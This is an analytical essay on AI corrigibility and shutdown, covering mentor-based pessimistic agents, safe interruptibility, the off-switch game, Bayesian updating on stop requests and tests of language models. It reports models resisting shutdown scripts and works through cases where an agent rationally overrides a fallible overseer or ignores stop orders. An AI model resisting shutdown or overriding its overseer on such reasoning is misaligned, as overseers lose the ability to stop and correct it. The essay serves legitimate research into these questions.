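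The agent also has theories about how its mentor behaves. To decide whether to ask for help, it draws one theory of the environment and one of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates the value of following that mentor in that environment. If this value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

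The proof uses the result that, for any β below 1, the greatest total variation distance between the truth and any of the agent's top theories tends to zero with probability 1. This is stronger than what the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies for the top theories, because that theorem concerns only the average forecast of all the theories. Roughly, a theory whose forecasts do not merge with the truth must lose its posterior probability, so it eventually drops out of the top theories.

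By itself, this covers only the path taken. Cohen and Hutter extend it to policies that the agent imitates with at least some fixed probability at infinitely many steps. A mentor matters because consultation makes the agent's path overlap with the mentor's. Three guarantees follow:

- In the limit, the agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.
- The probability that the agent consults the mentor tends to zero.
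- If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before.

Consultations die out because they teach the agent where the mentor's policy leads. As long as the mentor seemed likely to do much better, the agent would keep asking, and its top theories would come to agree about the mentor's policy. The agent's worst-case plan would then be worth at least about as much as following the mentor, so the agent would have little reason to ask. The decline therefore doesn't show that the agent knows what the mentor would think of an action neither has tried.

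The third guarantee uses almost the same construction as the dogmatic prior. For an event such as disabling the stop button, consider an environment that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two before the event, so the ratio of their posteriors stays fixed until then. The true environment's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, by the same kind of bound that Bengio and colleagues later used for their shortlist. If β is close enough to 1, the zero-reward environment therefore stays among the top theories. The worst-case value of disabling the button is then zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

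The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior probability. If the twin has a prior of 0.001, a 95 percent guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99995. If the prior is one in a billion, β must be within 5 × 10^−11 of 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could choose the first actions, so that the agent already assigns a much higher probability to the truth when it begins choosing its own.

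The guarantee does not require the designer to specify the event in advance, which is a considerable advantage over a list of forbidden acts. But it holds only if the event is simple enough for the agent to detect with its theories and the mentor will not cause it. The agent never learns what would happen if it disabled the button, because the guarantee keeps it from doing so. Its belief about that action may therefore be false, and nothing in the design would correct it.

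Pessimism also doesn't keep the agent close to its mentor's behaviour. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, although one action earns twice as much as the other. In the long run the agent picks the better action more than half the time, however high β is. The difference is welcome here, but an overseer could not rely on the agent to keep behaving as the mentor did.

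Apart from the bound on unprecedented events, these results hold only in the limit, so a designer cannot use them to work out how many consultations the agent will need. The agent is also intractable except with very simple sets of theories.

### Interruptions that need not distort learning

Unlike a mentor, who acts when the agent asks, an overseer may interrupt at any time and so affect what the agent learns about its task. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in 2016. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it learns a policy that would collect the most reward possible if no interruption ever happened again. The probability that the agent responds to an interruption must grow towards 1, but slowly enough that the agent still gets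 the uninterrupted experience it needs.

Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, meets the definition under certain conditions on exploration. It estimates the value of each action in each situation, and revises each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the *best* next action. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 and the best next action is worth 10, but the overseer forces the learner to take a next action worth 2. With a discount of 0.9, Q-learning revises its estimate towards 1 + 0.9 × 10, or 10. A method that used the value of the action actually taken would revise towards 1 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8, and could learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it.

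Safe interruptibility therefore works by keeping interruptions out of the agent's estimates. The agent learns the value of its options as if nobody would interrupt it again, which is false if the overseer is still there. This may be better than an accurate forecast for a designer who wants the agent not to avoid interruptions. But it doesn't help if the agent needs to predict them, for example to decide when to save its work.

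An agent that must keep trying every action to learn faces the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe, unless it can recover from all its mistakes. Q-learning also has no next action to evaluate after a final shutdown, whereas it does after an interruption from which the agent resumes.

More recent guidance puts less weight on what the agent learns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as system-level privileges that the agent cannot tamper with. A mechanism that met this standard would work even if the agent had concluded from its own survival that nobody would ever use it.

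## What a learner should infer from a request to stop

Without a tamper-proof mechanism, stopping an agent depends on its cooperation, which depends on what it infers from a request to stop. Knowing how often people intervene does not determine what the agent will infer. Agents A and B, for example, agreed on their overseer's override rate but disagreed about whether an override was evidence of a fault.

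### Thornley's theorem and Thorstad's reply

Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The agent cares about these actions only for their results. Thornley proves that, under five further conditions on its preferences and planning, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it would rather keep running, and try to cause it if it would rather shut down.

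Thorstad doubts that this describes an agent that has been asked to stop. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when told to. Its preference before the command does not determine what it does afterwards. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's setting, in which a person may request a shutdown and the agent updates its beliefs before choosing.

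He expects a request to stop to matter in two ways. It is a "credible signal" that carrying on may end very badly, so the agent should give rare, catastrophic outcomes a higher probability. Many agents will then prefer to shut down. An agent that cares about human preferences may also mind defying a request, in which case it no longer meets the theorem's requirement that an agent judge its actions only by their results.

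The first of these points is compatible with the theorem. The probabilities in Thornley's proof are the agent's own beliefs, so the proof also covers its beliefs after a request. If the request makes the agent prefer shutdown, the theorem implies that it will try to cause it. How much a request changes the agent's beliefs remains in dispute. Thorstad states no prior for catastrophe and no likelihoods for the request, and he does not appeal to any convergence theorem. His argument requires the agent to give catastrophe some probability beforehand, to expect requests to be more common when a catastrophe is near, and to count the catastrophe as a loss.

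For one of their results, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to acquire any of the reward functions that lead to the best performance in training, which leaves its behaviour in new situations almost unconstrained. Thorstad finds this implausible, because an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. He expects agents to extend what they have learned about shutdown requests to new cases in the same way. This is reasonable for familiar kinds of request, but we cannot infer from it what probability an agent will give to a catastrophe unlike anything in its experience.

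Thornley answers the second point, about an agent's aversion to defying people. He argues that developers could train an agent not to block its shutdown button, but could not be confident that the aversion was general enough to cover misleading arguments, decoy buttons and other methods they had not thought of. Nor could they be confident that it was strong enough to outweigh a large opportunity. Thorstad replies that an agent needs this special training only if it is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to desist. He thinks Thornley has shown that agents may not always do what people want, which is far from showing that they would ignore an emphatic warning of disaster.

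### How far one request moves the agent

Suppose an agent gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that carrying on would cause a catastrophe. It expects its overseer to request a stop with probability 0.9 if a catastrophe looms and 0.001 otherwise. After a request, its probability of catastrophe is

(0.9 × 0.000001) / (0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) = 0.0009.

The request has raised the probability the agent assigns to catastrophe by a factor of 900, but the agent is still more than 99.9 percent sure that carrying on is harmless. Stopping is better only if the posterior probability of catastrophe times the loss exceeds the probability of no catastrophe times the gain from continuing, so the loss must be more than about 1,100 times the gain.

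| Probability of catastrophe before the request | Probability after the request | Loss needed to justify stopping, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.0000009 | 1.1 million |
| One in a million | 0.0009 | 1,100 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.083 | 11 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.47 | 1.1 |
| One in 100 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Every prior in the table is regular over the two hypotheses, yet the loss needed to make an agent stop varies by a factor of ten million. Regularity ensures only that each agent would stop if the loss were large enough.

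A true catastrophe would easily involve a loss of 1,100 times the gain from finishing a task, which supports Thorstad. But if the loss is large enough, the agent should stop even without a request. When nobody requests a stop, the agent with the one-in-a-million prior lowers its probability of catastrophe to about one in ten million, so it should still stop if the loss is more than ten million times the gain. The request therefore changes what the agent should do only when the loss is between about 1,100 and ten million times the gain.

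The overseer's rate of false alarms matters as much as the prior. If an overseer interrupts 5 percent of harmless steps, a request to stop has a likelihood ratio of only 18, and the loss must be about 56,000 times the gain. If people reserved a special emergency signal for grave danger and used it mistakenly only once in 100,000 tasks, its ratio would be 90,000, and the loss would have to be only about 11 times the gain. This is a good reason to let people express how worried they are, as Thorstad suggests. Repeating an ordinary request helps less. Two requests from people who judged the situation independently would raise the agent's probability to 0.45, but a second request based on the same misunderstanding as the first would add almost nothing.

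An agent can learn the false-alarm rate from a log of harmless tasks, but only slowly if false alarms are rare. As we saw, an agent with a uniform prior overestimates a rate of 1 in 10,000 about tenfold after 1,000 tasks without a false alarm. That error would make it underestimate the strength of a request to stop as evidence by the same factor.

The other likelihood, the 0.9 probability of a request to stop when a catastrophe looms, is harder to learn because the agent has no record of how its overseer behaves in that situation. An agent that expected requests to be equally common whether or not a catastrophe loomed would not update on a request, and no log of harmless tasks would correct it. The convergence theorems therefore do not support the premise on which Thorstad's argument most depends. Near misses, drills or the records of other systems could provide evidence, but until the agent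 has such evidence, the figure comes from its prior.

The agent's probability of catastrophe also falls the longer it works without a disaster, so a first request to stop is less likely to convince it that there is danger. The lower probability may be correct if the work really is that safe. But if a catastrophe would have ended the agent's log, the clean record is subject to the same selection effect as a record of survival.

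### The off-switch game

Thorstad points to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which an agent tries to serve a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the framework's best-known model of shutdown. A robot is considering an action that would give a person utility U, which may be negative. The robot knows only a probability distribution for U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of zero, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person decide.

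If the person is rational, she allows the action when U is at least zero and switches the robot off otherwise. The robot then gets the benefit of every good action and avoids the harm of every bad one. Compared with acting at once, deferring gains

P(U is negative) × the average harm when U is negative.

The robot's expected gain from deferring rather than acting directly can never be negative. Compared with switching itself off, it gains the expected benefit of the good actions, which can't be negative either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot with a rational overseer never does worse by deferring, and that it does strictly better if it gives positive probability both to its plan being good (U > 0) and to its plan being bad (U < 0). This condition is a form of regularity, since the robot must not rule out that its plan is bad. In this model, a regular prior is enough to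 make the robot defer, however confident it is in its plan.

The result depends on a link between the person's choice and the value of the action. If the robot were equally likely to be switched off during good and bad actions, it would learn nothing about an action's value from being switched off. Deferring would then be worth only a fraction of U on average, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

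Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the theorem with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an artificial assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If he asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she approves, with an average utility of 30, and otherwise she gets zero, so asking has an expected utility of 18.

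If the range instead runs from −10 to 90, Rob is 90 percent sure Alice wants the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. Rob still asks, but the advantage of asking drops from 8 to 0.5.

### When the overseer may be wrong

So small an advantage does not survive much error. In Neth's version of the game, Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with some probability *e*, perhaps because the line is noisy, because she is lying or because she does not know what she wants. With the range from −10 to 90, deferring is now worth

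0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 45 − 0.1 × *e* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*e*.

This falls below 40, the value of booking at once, when *e* exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent.

The problem is that, at an error rate of 2 percent, Rob would override Alice's rejection of the hotel even though he learns a good deal from it. Her rejection raises his probability that she dislikes the hotel from 10 to about 84 percent. But he expects an average gain of 45 if she wants the hotel and an average loss of only 5 if she does not, so booking it against her stated wish still has a positive expected utility of about 2.8.

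The same calculation works for other priors. Let B be the probability that the action is good times its average benefit, and let H be the probability that it is bad times its average harm. If B is larger than H, deferring is better exactly when the error rate is below H/(B + H).

| Range of Alice's possible utility | Probability that she dislikes the hotel | Gain from asking if she never errs | Error rate above which Rob books without asking |
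|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40 percent | 8 | 31 percent |
| −20 to 80 | 20 percent | 2 | 5.9 percent |
| −10 to 90 | 10 percent | 0.5 | 1.2 percent |
| −1 to 99 | 1 percent | 0.005 | 0.01 percent |

For any error rate above zero, some regular prior makes Rob unwilling to defer. Neth thinks this undermines the purpose of the game. A deferential agent was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If whether the agent defers depends on its prior, designers have to specify the prior correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard.

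Neth agrees that Rob is acting rationally by his own lights when he does not defer to someone he thinks is likely to be mistaken. He also agrees that Rob's reasoning looks acceptable from outside if his prior is reasonable, but it can look very bad if his prior is strange, and the stakes may be much higher than a hotel bill. In another of Russell's examples, which Neth borrows, an agent carries out a plan to stop climate change without asking, although the plan will permanently turn the sky orange.

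Learning from people is therefore different from deferring to them. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent which maximises expected utility, and is certain that it will conditionalize, never expects to lose by receiving free information before it decides. This gives Rob a reason to hear Alice's answer if he can still ignore it. At an error rate of 2 percent, listening first and then choosing is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because he would book whatever she answered. Deferring is worth 39.68, because he can no longer overrule her.

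Neth notes that an agent may sometimes rationally refuse free information if it gives any probability to failing to conditionalize. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent ought to allow for such failures. An agent that rules nothing out, including errors in its own updating, therefore loses Good's guarantee that free information never lowers expected utility.

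Thorstad's statement of the shutdown problem includes "do not try to prevent shutdown requests", but an agent in his enriched setting has no opportunity to prevent one, because the request arrives before the agent acts. Good's theorem gives a partial answer to whether an agent would try. An agent that is free to ignore a request has no reason to prevent it, as long as listening does not itself lower the agent's utility. An agent that knows it would be bound by the request may have a reason to prevent it if it expects too many false alarms.

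### Whether learning ends deference

The table of hotel priors can also describe one agent over time. As Rob learns Alice's tastes, he becomes surer that his proposals are good and tolerates fewer errors from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this trade-off with a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She lets an action of utility U go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

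where a larger β means more mistakes. The robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They show that the gain from deferring, compared with the robot's best choice on its own, is

σ² × R − |μ| × P(correction).

R measures how strongly the person responds to the action's value, U. It is the average increase in her probability of allowing the action for each extra unit of U. A correction is a decision against the robot's best guess. The first term shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, but the second may not.

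For this kind of person, deferring is better exactly when σ² is greater than 2 × |μ| × β. When μ is positive, the robot thinks a good action worth U is e^(2μU/σ²) times as probable as a bad one worth −U. The person wrongly stops the good action e^(−U/β) times as often as she rightly stops the bad one. The expected loss from her wrong stops therefore equals the expected gain from her right ones when 2μ/σ² equals 1/β, and the gain is larger when σ² is greater than 2μβ.

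Suppose μ is 10 and β is 5, so the person allows an action worth exactly 10 about 88 percent of the time.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.0 |
| 0 | −1.2 |

If the robot starts with a standard deviation of 20, and each observation measures U with an error of the same size, three observations reduce the standard deviation to 10. If the robot's mean stays at 10, a fourth observation makes it prefer to act alone. It stops deferring because it has converged towards the truth about the action and has correct beliefs about the person.

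Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) extend the off-switch game to two agents that can each ask a person for supervision in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*. In a version where one agent defends against an adversary, they prove that any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs gives the defender a reason to ask a perfectly rational, well-disposed person. The defender never gains by asking a person who chooses at random or one who always picks the worse action.

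In the cases in between, if the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the agent should ask its supervisor when the supervisor is more likely to be right than it is. For example, an agent that is 80 percent sure which of two actions is better should ask a supervisor who is right 95 percent of the time, but act alone once it is more than 95 percent sure. Dable-Heath and colleagues find a similar, almost linear boundary between asking and acting alone when they average over many pairs of games.

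In an appendix they propose that two agents updating on a person's feedback will converge on her true preferences and eventually stop seeking supervision. Their calculations show that, if the person is not perfectly rational, deference disappears as the agents become certain which game they are playing. They have not yet modelled the learning itself, so it remains a hypothesis that agents would learn to stop deferring. The single-agent table above makes this plausible, but interactions between agents can have unexpected effects. In one region of an example where the agents may have to outguess each other, an agent becomes *more* willing to act under supervision as the supervisor becomes less rational.

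*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an online post about the off-switch game, describes a further difficulty that arises when the game has 100 rounds. If the person orders a shutdown in the first round, the robot may infer that its first proposal was bad and sit idle until it can propose something else, because shutting down would sacrifice the other 99 rounds. Letting the person also answer "wait" fixes this, because a shutdown order then means that none of the available actions is worthwhile. But people may misjudge long plans, and asking them about every small step takes time. In the second hotel example, Rob gains only 0.5 by asking an infallible Alice, so he would not ask if the burden on her were greater than that.

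A commenter on the post argues that human error is mostly harmless if the agent knows exactly how the person errs, and that the real danger is a wrong model of the person or of her values. This is right if the aim is to serve her interests, because with an accurate model Rob overrides Alice only when doing so benefits her on average. But it does little to reassure an overseer who wants to be able to stop the agent whether or not its model is accurate.

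True beliefs about a fallible overseer therefore favour deference only while she knows something relevant that the agent does not. An agent can learn how often the overseer errs and still be uncertain about each action. Suppose Rob has learned that Alice errs 1 percent of the time, but every hotel is new and his uncertainty about her reaction always covers the range from −10 to 90. Deferring is worth 40.09 each time, so he keeps asking however long he works for her. If she instead errs 2 percent of the time, he stops deferring once he learns this, though he would have continued if he had mistakenly believed that she never errs.

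A designer could deliberately keep the robot uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot more willing to defer but less useful. In their simulations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches that of a correct Bayesian posterior, and extra uncertainty reduces that value more when more actions are available.

### When the prior is wrong

The agents so far have had accurate models of the people they serve. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens when a programming error makes the model wrong. In his example, a system chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. A person knows the risky path's value and can give the system orders. But there is a 10 percent chance that the system's reward function contains a sign error, which makes the system value the risky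 path at 2 or 54 instead. A system with this error prefers the risky path whatever it learns, so no order changes its choice.

The worst combination, a faulty system and a harmful path, has a 5 percent probability and contributes −2.5 to the expected result. The most people can gain in any other case is 2, so the expected result is negative whatever orders they give. Adding a shutdown request does not help, because the faulty system has no incentive to comply.

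Carey's worked cases all use a faulty reward function, but he notes that an erroneous prior could cause the same problems, and that the agent's posterior would then fail to approach the truth. In the hotel example, if Rob's prior for Alice's utility runs from 0 to 90, it breaks Cromwell's rule by giving zero probability to her disliking the booking, so Rob must interpret every rejection as a mistake.

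Regularity would prevent that extreme case, but even a test of the agent's forecasts can miss subtler errors. Under one proposed safeguard, the agent follows a person's orders for a while and takes over only if its model has predicted them well. Carey describes an agent that treats a better and a worse action as the same, and always performs the worse one when it acts for itself. The person keeps ordering the better action, and the agent predicts every order correctly because it has one label for both. It passes the test and then performs the worse action indefinitely. If the better action was to shut down, the agent would permanently ignore requests to stop.

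Carey concludes that a shutdown button should not depend on a correct prior. If the system in his example must obey any stop order, people can order the safe path and stop the system if it disobeys. They then get 1 in 90 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. The loss returns if a faulty system can find a route around the point where the button works. He therefore favours a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately, in a system that has some incentive to keep the module.

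Another approach removes the agent's preference about how long it runs. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to compare outcomes only when they have the same length. Such an agent would have no reason to prolong its operation, whatever it believed about the overseer. Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. In one of his examples, an agent can press a button that extends a short game and gives it time to collect more coins. A perfectly neutral agent chooses the longer game only half the time, however many coins it offers. Such an agent also could not prefer to stop early even if a request had convinced it of danger, and Thorstad's own argument relies on that kind of response.

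### What tests of current models show

Experiments with language models have had mixed results. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who asked thirteen models to solve a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

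Instructions to comply with shutdown greatly reduced resistance in GPT-5, to 0 percent, and in o3, to 2 percent, but resistance in Grok 4 fell only to 72 percent. It was still 67 percent when the instructions made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2 percent when Grok 4 was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then tested whether unclear instructions caused the remaining resistance. Thorstad reports that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next task. It also disappeared when the models were told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

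Thorstad takes these results as only weak evidence that future agents would resist shutdown when a catastrophe threatened. None of the tasks could cause serious harm, and once the models had instructions to comply, most of the resistance came from one model. The results are also weak evidence for his account of why agents would comply. The models complied after learning that they would be replaced, but their replacement was not evidence that continuing was dangerous. They may simply have followed clearer instructions.

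Nor can such tests reveal a model's prior. In the stop-request calculation, the agent stops when

prior odds of catastrophe × likelihood ratio of the request × (loss / gain)

is greater than 1. An agent with a prior of one in a million stops if it thinks the request has a likelihood ratio of 900 and values the loss at 2,000 times the gain. So does an agent with a prior of 1 in 1,000 that accepts the same ratio and values the loss at only twice the gain. For both, the product is about 1.8. An agent that carries on may have ruled catastrophe out, may regard the request as noise or may not care about the harm.

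Experimenters could learn more by varying the stakes and comparing a model's choices with and without a request. If the model behaved like a Bayesian agent that maximises expected utility, the comparison would reveal the likelihood ratio it gave to the request. It would not separate the model's prior from the weight it puts on harm, because halving one and doubling the other leaves every choice the same. But a language model may not behave like such an agent. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer architecture obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. A model may stop on request without having any estimate of the probability of catastrophe that the request could change.
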